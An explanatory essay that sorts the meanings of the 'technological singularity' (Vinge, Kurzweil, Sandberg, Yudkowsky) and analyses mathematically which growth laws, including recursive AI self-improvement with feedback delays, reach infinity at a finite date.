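# Which notions of a technological singularity are incoherent, implausible or not singular

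## What people have meant by "the singularity", and how to state a claim so that it can be tested

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technology, and in most recent versions artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so fast or so deeply that the old ways of living and planning no longer apply. Writers have used the term in roughly this sense since the 1950s, but they have applied it to different things: a rate of growth, a kind of machine, a date past which nobody can forecast, and occasionally a quantity that becomes infinite.

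Statements from 2026 show the trouble this causes. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026), but in December that humanity is "on the eve" of it (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). A few days before the December remark came out, Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, told an audience at MIT that humanity had reached the foothills of the singularity, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, might be only a few years off (Huxiu, *诺奖得主哈萨比斯：人类已行至“奇点的山脚下”，AGI 或只剩几年*, 2026, in Chinese). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had played the subject down over the summer as an invented concept (IT之家, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代*, 2026).

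These people may not disagree, because they may be talking about different things. Reporters explained Altman's word to their readers in different ways. ABC News defined the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. IT之家 defined it as the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence as a whole and then develops faster than people can predict or control. Sanders wrote of advances so rapid that they escape human control and comprehension, and added that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. An AI system that speeds up its own development by a few per cent meets the ABC definition, even if it is much less capable than a person and people still control it.

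Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who worked on the subject for years with a think tank called the Sapience Project, concluded that some proposed "singularities" are implausible, some incoherent and some not singular. He did not say which were which in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016). An incoherent claim contradicts itself. An implausible claim could be true, but the evidence does not support it. A claim that is not singular may be true but describes something ordinary, such as steady growth. One has to know what a claim means before judging which of these faults it has, if any.

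### Where the word comes from

The word's use in print goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation of von Neumann's about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers often quote this as von Neumann's definition, but the wording is Ulam's and the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines.

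The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), though he did not use the word singularity. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

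The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" with machines of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in Danaylov (2012), *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he compared the arrival of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded" and said he expected it between 2005 and 2030. He also remarked that von Neumann had apparently been thinking only of normal progress.

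The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. The book describes the singularity as a future period, rather than a point, in which technology changes so quickly that human life is "irreversibly transformed". *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) reports that Kurzweil set the date around 2045.

### Nine meanings

Vinge's essay uses the word in several senses at once, and it is not unusual in this. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went through the literature and sorted the senses. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, arrived at nine:

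- Accelerating change. Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change along with it. Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
- Self-improving technology. Better tools make it quicker to develop the next, still better tools. This needs no intelligent machine: a good lathe helps to build a better lathe.
- Intelligence explosion. Smarter systems improve themselves and become smarter again, in a strong feedback loop. Sandberg lists Good and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky here.
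- Superintelligence. Minds much smarter than human ones come into existence, by whatever route and at whatever speed.
- Prediction horizon. Change becomes so rapid, or the new minds so superior, that people today cannot foresee what happens afterwards. This is Vinge's sense, or one of them.
- Phase transition. Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as it did when single cells joined into many-celled bodies. Humanity might give way to other kinds of mind, or become part of some larger organism.
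- Complexity disaster. Growing interconnection brings growing rewards and growing instability, until a crisis forces the whole system to behave differently.
- Inflexion point. Growth follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The singularity is the moment in the middle when acceleration turns into slowing down.
- Infinite progress. The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity within a finite time.

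Sandberg writes of infinite progress, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception in the paper is the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined a collapsing universe that reaches an infinite state of information at its final moment. Even this infinity is odd, because the universe's inhabitants would never experience reaching it and nothing would come after it.

This matters as much for critics as for believers. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the subject as unphysical. A proof that nothing in nature becomes infinite would refute only the last item on the list, leaving the other eight unaffected.

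One meaning of "the singularity" can also hold without another. For example, machines could become superintelligent without progress accelerating, though most people would expect the two to go together. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. People pay little attention to differences between machines that are all much stupider than they are. The human range is narrow, so machines cross it quickly once they reach it, and this seems like a sudden leap to onlookers even though the rate of improvement hasn't changed.

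If the singularity is the inflexion point, it is the moment when growth starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of infinite progress. Yudkowsky objected to this usage for another reason in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), saying that it is a definition without an argument. Calling the moment of fastest change a singularity doesn't show why that moment should matter or what would come of it. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies equally to anyone who announces that a singularity has begun without giving an argument.

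Sandberg adds distinctions that apply to all nine. The change might happen to one machine or a small group, or to the whole world economy. It might run on the timescale of computers or of centuries, and it might be an event or a long process. A reader told that "the singularity" is close can reasonably ask about each of these.

### Doubling and infinity

People discussing the singularity often confuse two notions from mathematics. The first is the mathematical singularity, a point at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity or stops being defined. In claims about the future, that point is a date. Suppose a quantity equals one divided by the number of years left until the start of 2045. Its value is 0.1 with ten years left, 1 with one year left, about 365 with one day left, and almost 8,800 with one hour left. At the start of 2045, the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

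The other notion is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time and so always takes the same time to double. At 2 per cent a year, doubling takes about 35 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase at that rate takes almost 350 years, as Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If the quantity doubles every two years instead, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years. After a century at that pace, the quantity is about a million billion times its original size, but it is still finite, as it is at every later date.

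So an argument from exponential growth gives no reason to expect a mathematical singularity. Only some kinds of faster-than-exponential growth reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. He calls this a quibble, but it matters to anyone trying to work out what is being promised.

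Eden and colleagues think the word "singularity" owes less to mathematical functions than to black holes. At the centre of a black hole, physical theory gives infinite values for density and the curvature of space-time, which suggests that these measures no longer mean anything there. The event horizon, some distance out, is a boundary that light from inside cannot cross. Writers on the singularity borrow from both. They use the centre to represent the idea that an IQ score would be meaningless for a superintelligent mind, and the horizon to represent the idea that nobody can predict what comes next. These are separate claims. Density does not become infinite at the event horizon, and the future can become impossible to predict without any quantity becoming infinite.

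### The three parts of a claim

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the singularity, uses a three-part definition from Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts that its growth will accelerate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

Eden and colleagues found that writers track different quantities: computations per second per dollar, economic output, the energy flowing through a system relative to its mass, or the shrinking gaps between milestones in evolution. The choice matters because computing can get cheaper at the predicted rate while the economy grows no faster than before. A chart of computing prices is therefore evidence about economic growth only if an argument links the two.

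"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added in each period, from relative growth, the percentage added. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 has constant absolute growth. One that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows exponentially, so its relative growth is constant while its absolute growth rises. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense, but people normally mean relative growth when they speak of a growth rate. In a sentence that Eden and colleagues quote from the 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, Alvin and Heidi Toffler wrote that the output of advanced societies doubles every fifteen years, and that the doubling times are shrinking. The first claim describes exponential growth, while the second is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

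A discontinuity here is a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend would suggest, though not necessarily a literal jump in a curve. In the version that Thorstad examines, the quantity that changes is the general intelligence of AI systems, and it grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. The discontinuity is a state in which humanity's fate depends on machines vastly more intelligent than people. Among advocates, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about economic growth as a separate matter that deserves serious consideration, so even a complete refutation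 of this version would not refute them.

Not everyone who uses the word would accept the form. Eden and colleagues treated acceleration and discontinuity as jointly necessary and sufficient, at least for deciding whether a manuscript was about the technological singularity. Eden later added superintelligence as a third requirement and held that all careful accounts share it. Both claims seem too strong. Sandberg's model of machines that improve by a fixed amount each year has a discontinuity but no acceleration, and a complexity disaster does not require superintelligence. Walsh defined the singularity as the time when some reasonable measure of intelligence increases exponentially. This definition has a quantity and a growth law but no discontinuity, so machines that became 2 per cent more intelligent every year would meet it.

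Some people accept only part of the claim. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson agrees that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may be the next step in evolution, but denies that this step would be more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity. The three-part form makes this precise disagreement easy to locate. It is probably best to treat the three parts as questions to put to a speaker, without expecting them to capture everything the word has meant.

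Hassabis's statement at MIT can be put in three-part form roughly like this: the general ability of AI systems is growing, it will reach the human level within a few years, and the effect will be at least ten times as large as that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast. This includes a discontinuity, with numbers attached, but no acceleration. Steady growth can also produce something within a few years, and "ten times as fast" describes a high speed, which need not be rising. According to Huxiu, Hassabis also said that current systems still make mistakes on basic problems and cannot yet come up with a conjecture as original as the Riemann hypothesis. The quantity is therefore a little doubtful too, since ability that uneven may not be a single quantity.

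Altman's December statement has the opposite gap. The quantity is how smart AI models are compared with people. Recursive self-improvement would accelerate it, and Altman told the interviewers he was not very confident that people could fully start this process without anything going wrong. The third part, the discontinuity, is that people stop being able to understand or predict events, but the statement gives no threshold of machine intelligence at which this happens. Without one, nobody can tell whether the change from "in" the singularity to "on the eve of" it, within five months, was a retraction or just looser wording.

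Stating a testable claim about the singularity is not hard if one is willing to be wrong. For example, one could claim that from 2027 the time AI systems need to double their score on some fixed measure will halve with each new generation, and that by 2030 expert forecasts of technology one year ahead will do no better than chance. This claim may be silly, but anyone could check it, unlike most announcements of a singularity.

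### Claims that contradict themselves

A speaker can fill in every part of a claim and still say something that cannot be true, because the parts conflict. Yudkowsky's 2007 post addresses this problem by dividing talk of the singularity into three schools and giving each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies such as AI will arrive. |
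| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | If technology creates smarter minds, those minds can improve intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels before it hits physical limits. |

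Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law, the observation that computer chip capacity doubles about every two years. If smarter-than-human AI arrives well before 2099, the forecaster is claiming to know what happens in a world shaped by superhuman minds, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The forecaster is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the pace set by human engineers, even though much faster minds would be doing the engineering. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, chips would improve far faster than that.

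Yudkowsky did not spell out how the event horizon conflicts with the intelligence explosion. Anyone who says that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits is predicting what happens after superhuman minds appear. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict the surge. It might stall, or the new minds might have no interest in building successors.

Some claims about the singularity seem contradictory but apply to different periods. Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and said that existing models fail after it arrives. These claims are consistent because he relies on the hardware trend only for the period before then. A contradiction arises only if someone extends the same trend past that point, which, according to Danaylov's summary, is Yudkowsky's complaint about Kurzweil.

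Someone in Kurzweil's position could also reply that totals are easier to predict than details. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, computing power per dollar might stay on its curve even if nobody can foresee how the computers will be used. This position is coherent, but it requires giving up the word "absolutely" in the strong event-horizon claim. It also does not help much against the intelligence explosion, which is supposed to bend the curve itself.

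The weaker versions are consistent with one another. One can believe that technological change has sped up, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could help to build still smarter ones. The feedback in the third claim would even help to explain the acceleration in the first. But the combined claim is much less specific. It includes no date or rate of growth, and it is compatible with a transition that takes a century. The consistency of the three claims is also no evidence that any of them is true.

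Altman's December remarks seem to pass this test narrowly. In the interview that Sanders describes, Altman said it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do. Altman also forecast an end to the common cold and a much richer society, and mentioned nanobots and space elevators as things AI might design. Nobody could make such a list if the strong event-horizon claim were true, but the list is compatible with the weaker view that the future will be strange and forecasts shaky, even if it is bold. Altman also treats the horizon as something policy could hold off, since Altman wants governments to limit how far models may get ahead of people, so that people can still "make good predictions about the future".

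Once a claim is complete and free of contradiction, the easiest check is to calculate whether the growth it relies on reaches infinity at a finite date, and whether steady growth in computing power, the usual example, does so. If a formula does produce an infinity, the next question is whether the infinity belongs to the thing being measured or only to the chosen scale. The evidence comes after that, starting with whether past growth points to a date and whether self-improving AI would grow fast enough, and then what happens when growth runs into limits. The claims about foresight and about a break in history can come last, because either could be true even if no quantity becomes infinite.

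## Which kinds of growth reach infinity at a finite date

In recursive self-improvement, as Chan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, better AI systems enlarge the research workforce that builds their successors. The simplest way to write this feedback down is a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the quantity that grows, such as the ability of AI systems or the amount of research they can do. The left-hand side is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent r measures how strong the feedback is. Doubling A makes it grow twice as fast if r is 1 and four times as fast if r is 2.

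If k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solution for r = 1 is A = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. For r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

| Time | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |

With r = 1, every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time, so infinitely many doublings take an infinite amount of time. But with r = 2, A takes half a unit to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, an eighth to go from 4 to 8, and so on, and these times add up to exactly 1 unit.

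In this equation, any exponent above 1, but not 1 itself, gives an infinity at a finite date, and that date gets later as the exponent approaches 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) calculated in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the infinity comes at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1 and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of 1.01, A has already grown to about 10^30 at time 50, and any real quantity would probably have stopped following the equation by then.

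### A test for any growth law

Real feedback need not take the convenient form of a power of A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore uses a more general law, in which the speed of growth is some function f(A) of the current level, and looks for the condition under which A reaches infinity at a finite date.

The reasoning is the same as for a car journey. If A is growing at speed f(A), it takes a time of 1/f(A) to gain one small unit, just as a car at 50 kilometres an hour takes a fiftieth of an hour to cover a kilometre. Adding up these times from the starting level to some target gives the time needed to reach the target. Adding them up all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity, if there is one:

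T = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A reaches infinity at time T if this integral is finite and the function f stays above zero as A grows. If f falls to zero, A levels off. If the integral is infinite, A does not reach infinity at any finite time, however fast it grows.

Mathematicians name this test after Osgood, who used a condition of this kind in 1898 to determine when a differential equation has only one solution, according to *Sharp uniqueness conditions for one-dimensional, autonomous ordinary differential equations* (2018). Ord's contribution is to apply the test to AI and to point out that some growth is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

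His main example is f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to log A. The number of researchers then grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Because log A rises without limit, A eventually grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is infinite, so there is no singularity.

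The solution is a double exponential, which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Starting from e, A is about 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2, about 500 million at time 3 and about 5 × 10^23 at time 4. The doubling times shrink towards zero, as they do when f(A) = A², but too slowly for A to reach infinity at a finite time. Going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41 and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. The sum of these times grows without limit, but so slowly that A doubles a thousand times in about seven units. Kurzweil preferred this law to the ones that reach infinity, for reasons covered with the evidence on computing power.

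A small change in the growth law can determine whether it reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec studied a similar growth law, x(1 + log x), which also gives a double exponential, and found that squaring the logarithmic factor produces a singularity. Starting from 1, his original law gives about 4.3 at time 0.9, while the version with the squared factor gives about 8,100 and becomes infinite at time 1.

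These are the most useful rows of the long table of growth laws in Ord's paper. T is the date at which the quantity becomes infinite, and the middle column leaves out constants.

| Speed of growth, f(A) | How A grows over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t (linear) | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t (exponential) | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) (double exponential) | No |
| A log A × log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) (triple exponential) | No |
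| A × (log A)² | e^(1/(T − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(T − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(T − t) (hyperbolic) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(T − t) | Yes |

Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which happens whenever f(A)/A rises without limit. It is singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, every row below the exponential one is super-exponential, but only the last four are singular. Hyperbolic growth, in which A is proportional to one over a power of the time remaining, is the best-known singular kind, but not the only one.

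Singular growth is not always faster growth. Under f(A) = e^A, growth lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment and then catches up, so a person living through it would have very little warning. It is also hard to say how likely a real process is to follow f(A) = A log A. An economist who assumes a power law will regard even r = 1 as a knife-edge that the exponent would hit only by luck. Ord replies that the other possibilities look so unlikely because a power law was assumed. That seems fair, but he also concedes that, for equations of this type, super-exponential growth that isn't singular occupies a narrow zone. His stronger argument for such growth is based on the time that feedback takes.

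### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists make the same distinction under different names. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones define a Type I growth explosion as one in which growth rates increase without bound but stay finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopt both terms in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, where the possible effects of AI range from a fall in growth to, at the extreme, these two explosions.

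Aghion and colleagues show how each type could come about. Suppose machines replace people in every task needed to produce goods, while technology keeps improving at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. The growth rate of output then has a constant part and a part that rises exponentially as technology improves. This is a Type I explosion because the growth rate has no upper limit, but the rise could be too gradual to seem explosive within a long lifetime. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the economy starts out growing at 7 per cent, growth reaches about 12 per cent after 35 years and 22 per cent after 70.

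If machines also replace people in research, better technology produces more output, some of the output becomes more machines, and the machines produce better technology. In Aghion and colleagues' simple version of this loop, technology, A, improves at a speed of A^(1 + φ), where φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, the result is a Type II explosion. For example, if φ is a half and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at time 2. If φ is zero or below, this version produces no explosion of either type. Aghion and colleagues think low values are plausible because new ideas may be getting harder to find.

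Infinite output doesn't always require full automation. In one of their models, in which capital can replace labour fairly easily, automating half of the tasks in production and half of those in research can suffice if ideas raise output strongly enough. Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong and credited Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. Where people are harder to replace, the tasks that still need them limit growth.

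Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. Their reading of Vinge is rather loose. Sandberg points out that Vinge's essay has no quantitative model, and that whether the feedback it describes would reach infinity depends on the exact form of the equations. "Explosive growth" can refer to either type, so a reader needs to know which one is meant, and probably also how many years it takes.

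### Computers that design computers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built the earliest model of this kind to estimate how long it would take to get from one machine as capable as a human scientist to a great many. The model assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years when the computer science community has its normal size, and every two years if artificial scientists double the community. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial scientists.

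Writing c for the size of the community, human and artificial together, Solomonoff arrived at roughly this equation:

dc/dt = 0.087 × (c² − 1) + R

R is the rate of spending on AI. A value of 1 means that a year's spending, at the initial prices, buys machines equal to the whole human community. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth follows the law with exponent 2, so any positive spending leads to infinity. By Solomonoff's figures, this takes 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop rather than the spending.

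Solomonoff did not expect growth to reach infinity. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point. He forecast instead that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of the middle case.

Moravec's 1999 note *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* presents a similar model. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, computer speed grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date. The same happens if humans keep working alongside them.

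Moravec then challenged his own assumption that discoveries simply multiply one another's effects, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth still reached infinity at a finite date when computer speed grew only as the square of knowledge. It became exponential only when speed was proportional to knowledge.

Sandberg and Ord both think that an infinity nobody believes in does not discredit these models, and they seem to be right. An exponential describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish very well even though the dish will fill up. A hyperbola could describe the early part of an intelligence explosion in the same way, with something missing from the model taking over near the infinity. This supports using the model to describe a period, but not treating the date of the infinity as the date of an event.

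### When each round of feedback takes time

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations both implicitly assume that every gain in ability immediately speeds up the next. In practice, someone has to design and manufacture a chip before it can help with the next design, and an AI system has to finish training before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions. For some kinds of AI improvement, it is months or years.

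Suppose each round takes the same time, and each round raises A to A + A². This is the step-by-step version of the law with exponent 2. Starting from 1, five rounds give:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

The number of digits in A roughly doubles every round. After ten rounds, A has 209 digits but is still finite. With one round as the unit of time, the smooth equation reaches infinity at the end of round one, when A is 2 in the step-by-step version.

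If rounds have a fixed length, no growth function reaches infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if each round adds e^A, which produces towers of exponentials.

A can't reach infinity at a finite date because the generation time stays constant. The doubling time alone would misleadingly suggest that it can. In the fifth round A doubles almost eleven times, so its doubling time averages about a tenth of a round, and that average keeps falling towards zero.

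Reaching infinity at a finite date therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Under Ord's Singularity Theorem, feedback that comes in rounds takes A to infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave A finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total. Now suppose the generation times have a finite total and the gains grow without limit when added up. Then for any level, some round carries A past it, and that round finishes before the date at which the generation times reach their total. So A passes every level before that date, which is what a singularity means.

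Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord compares two processes. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, at about time 2.1, it has 620 digits. A never reaches infinity at a finite time, because the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., add up without limit. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100.6, so A reaches infinity by then. Yet at time 100, with about half a unit left, the process has added only about 516 to A.

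In practice, the process that stays finite is the more explosive of the two. The theorem establishes whether growth is singular, but readers also need the actual numbers to judge whether it would be alarming.

Some kinds of delay still allow growth to reach infinity at a finite date. The mathematician Yu Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, studied equations in which growth depends on a memory of all past values, weighted towards recent ones. If the speed of growth is that memory raised to the power p, the quantity reaches infinity exactly when p is above 1, the same threshold as without delay. This is probably because the memory always includes the very recent past, so part of each gain feeds back almost at once. With a fixed delay, nothing feeds back until the full wait is over, and Ord notes that this rules out a singularity.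 The question for AI is then whether there is a minimum wait before one improvement can contribute to the next.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

Ord illustrates the theorem with a simplified version of Solomonoff's idea. Computers do the research that makes computers faster, so every doubling of their speed halves the time needed for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings finish by the end of year 4, and computing speed becomes infinite.

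After seven doublings, at about 3.97 years, speed has risen 128-fold, and the next doubling would take less than six days. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a week, perhaps because a new design needs that long to test. Speed then doubles once a week, reaching 256 times the starting speed at the end of year 4 and about a billion billion times at the end of year 5. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches infinity.

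If the floor were a minute or a second, the conclusion would be the same, only with a faster exponential. Progress can also reach infinity without such regular halving. Moravec found that it does if the speed of each generation rises with the square of its number, so that the tenth generation works a hundred times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, progress reaches infinity after about 3.3 years. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, progress never reaches infinity.

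With a floor, growth is exponential only if each round multiplies A by a constant factor. If each round adds a constant amount, growth is linear. If the factor keeps rising, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth remains faster than exponential but still doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time for each round of improvement. The loops that might improve AI take anywhere from decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months, for redesigning the main stage of training, to seconds, for rewriting the software wrapped around a finished model. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements unless the slow ones also advance. This is a judgement rather than a proven result, but anyone who expects a true infinity has to believe that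 every essential step can become arbitrarily quick. Ord instead pictures exponential growth at human speed, then super-exponential growth while machines take over and the rounds get shorter, then faster exponential growth at machine speed until A approaches a ceiling.

### Why rising growth rates don't prove a coming infinity

A quantity's growth rate can keep rising without the quantity reaching infinity at a finite date. In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after that, and so on, yet it is finite at every date. Inferring a coming infinity from rising growth rates is a common mistake, and a natural one for anyone who has worked only with the power-law equation, where all super-exponential growth is singular.

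If the growth rate of A after t months is 0.1t per month, A grows by a factor of exp(0.05t²) in those t months. That factor is about 1,300 after one year and about 3 trillion after two. But A is finite at every date, and in the long run it grows more slowly than a double exponential.

Monthly growth rates of roughly 11, 16 and 32 per cent fit a hyperbola, in which the rate is 32 per cent divided by the number of months left before it becomes infinite, one month after the last reading. Measurement errors of a few percentage points would be enough to confuse this series with a steady rise of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The steady rise gives a rate of 40 per cent for the following month, when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

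Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose estimating the exponent directly, by logging the capability of AI systems over time and measuring how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability. Their theorem is sound. If that speed always stays above a constant times capability to some fixed power greater than 1, capability becomes infinite by a date one can calculate. But a log can't show that this condition always holds, because it covers only the levels that systems have already reached, while the integral test adds up waiting times all the way to infinity.

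A measured exponent above 1 does not guarantee a singularity. Under the growth law A log A, the measured exponent is about 1.14 when A is 1,000 and about 1.07 when A is a million. It stays above 1 at every level, but the law eventually falls behind every fixed power above 1 and produces no singularity. If a law instead equals A² until A reaches 1,000 and then continues as 1,000 × A, an observer would measure an exponent of exactly 2 throughout a thousandfold rise, yet A would never reach infinity at a finite date. The opposite error is also possible, since weak feedback today does not exclude strong feedback at levels nobody has seen.

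Past data may not contain the relevant feedback. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) models a world in which humans double the capability of AI, A, every 18 months until it matches their own and AI takes over the work of improving itself. If A then grows at a rate proportional to A², it reaches infinity 2.16 years after the takeover. If the rate is proportional to A log A, A never reaches infinity at a finite date. The two histories are identical until the takeover, so measurements made before then cannot distinguish them.

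Even if the feedback is already operating, it can be too weak to notice. In Moravec's model of humans and computers working together, if human work alone would double computer speed every two years, computer speed is less than 1 per cent above a pure exponential fourteen years before it becomes infinite. About three years before, it is 58 per cent above, which is noticeable, but there is little time left to debate the cause.

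Random shocks make hyperbolic growth harder to predict and to recognize. In Kendiukhov's simulations, the explosion came after 25 periods without shocks. With shocks, it came after 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it never came. Strong shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) addresses the same problem by treating the date of the infinity as uncertain. Among the questions it lists as unanswerable with the standard equation is how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

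Measurement is still useful. Ord counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, and would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling. He suggests that the leading AI companies report their generation times, particularly for the main training stage and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. These reports could not confirm that growth will reach infinity at a finite date, because generation times that have shortened so far may stop shortening. But a good engineering argument that some essential step will always take at least a day would rule out such growth for feedback that must wait for that step, whatever growth rates people measure.

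## Is steady growth in computing power a singularity?

People who say a singularity is coming usually point to computers, which have become cheaper and faster at a fairly steady rate for decades. The best-known description of this trend is Moore's law, which has several versions. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every two years. Figures that Thorstad cites fit this almost exactly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold rise, or 25 doublings in 50 years.

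The computer scientist Ed Felten uses a faster version in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. He describes the speed and capacity of computers as doubling every 18 months, or growing about 60 per cent a year. Over fifty years that gives 33 doublings, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. The two versions then differ more than 250-fold, so a forecaster's result depends on which one they use.

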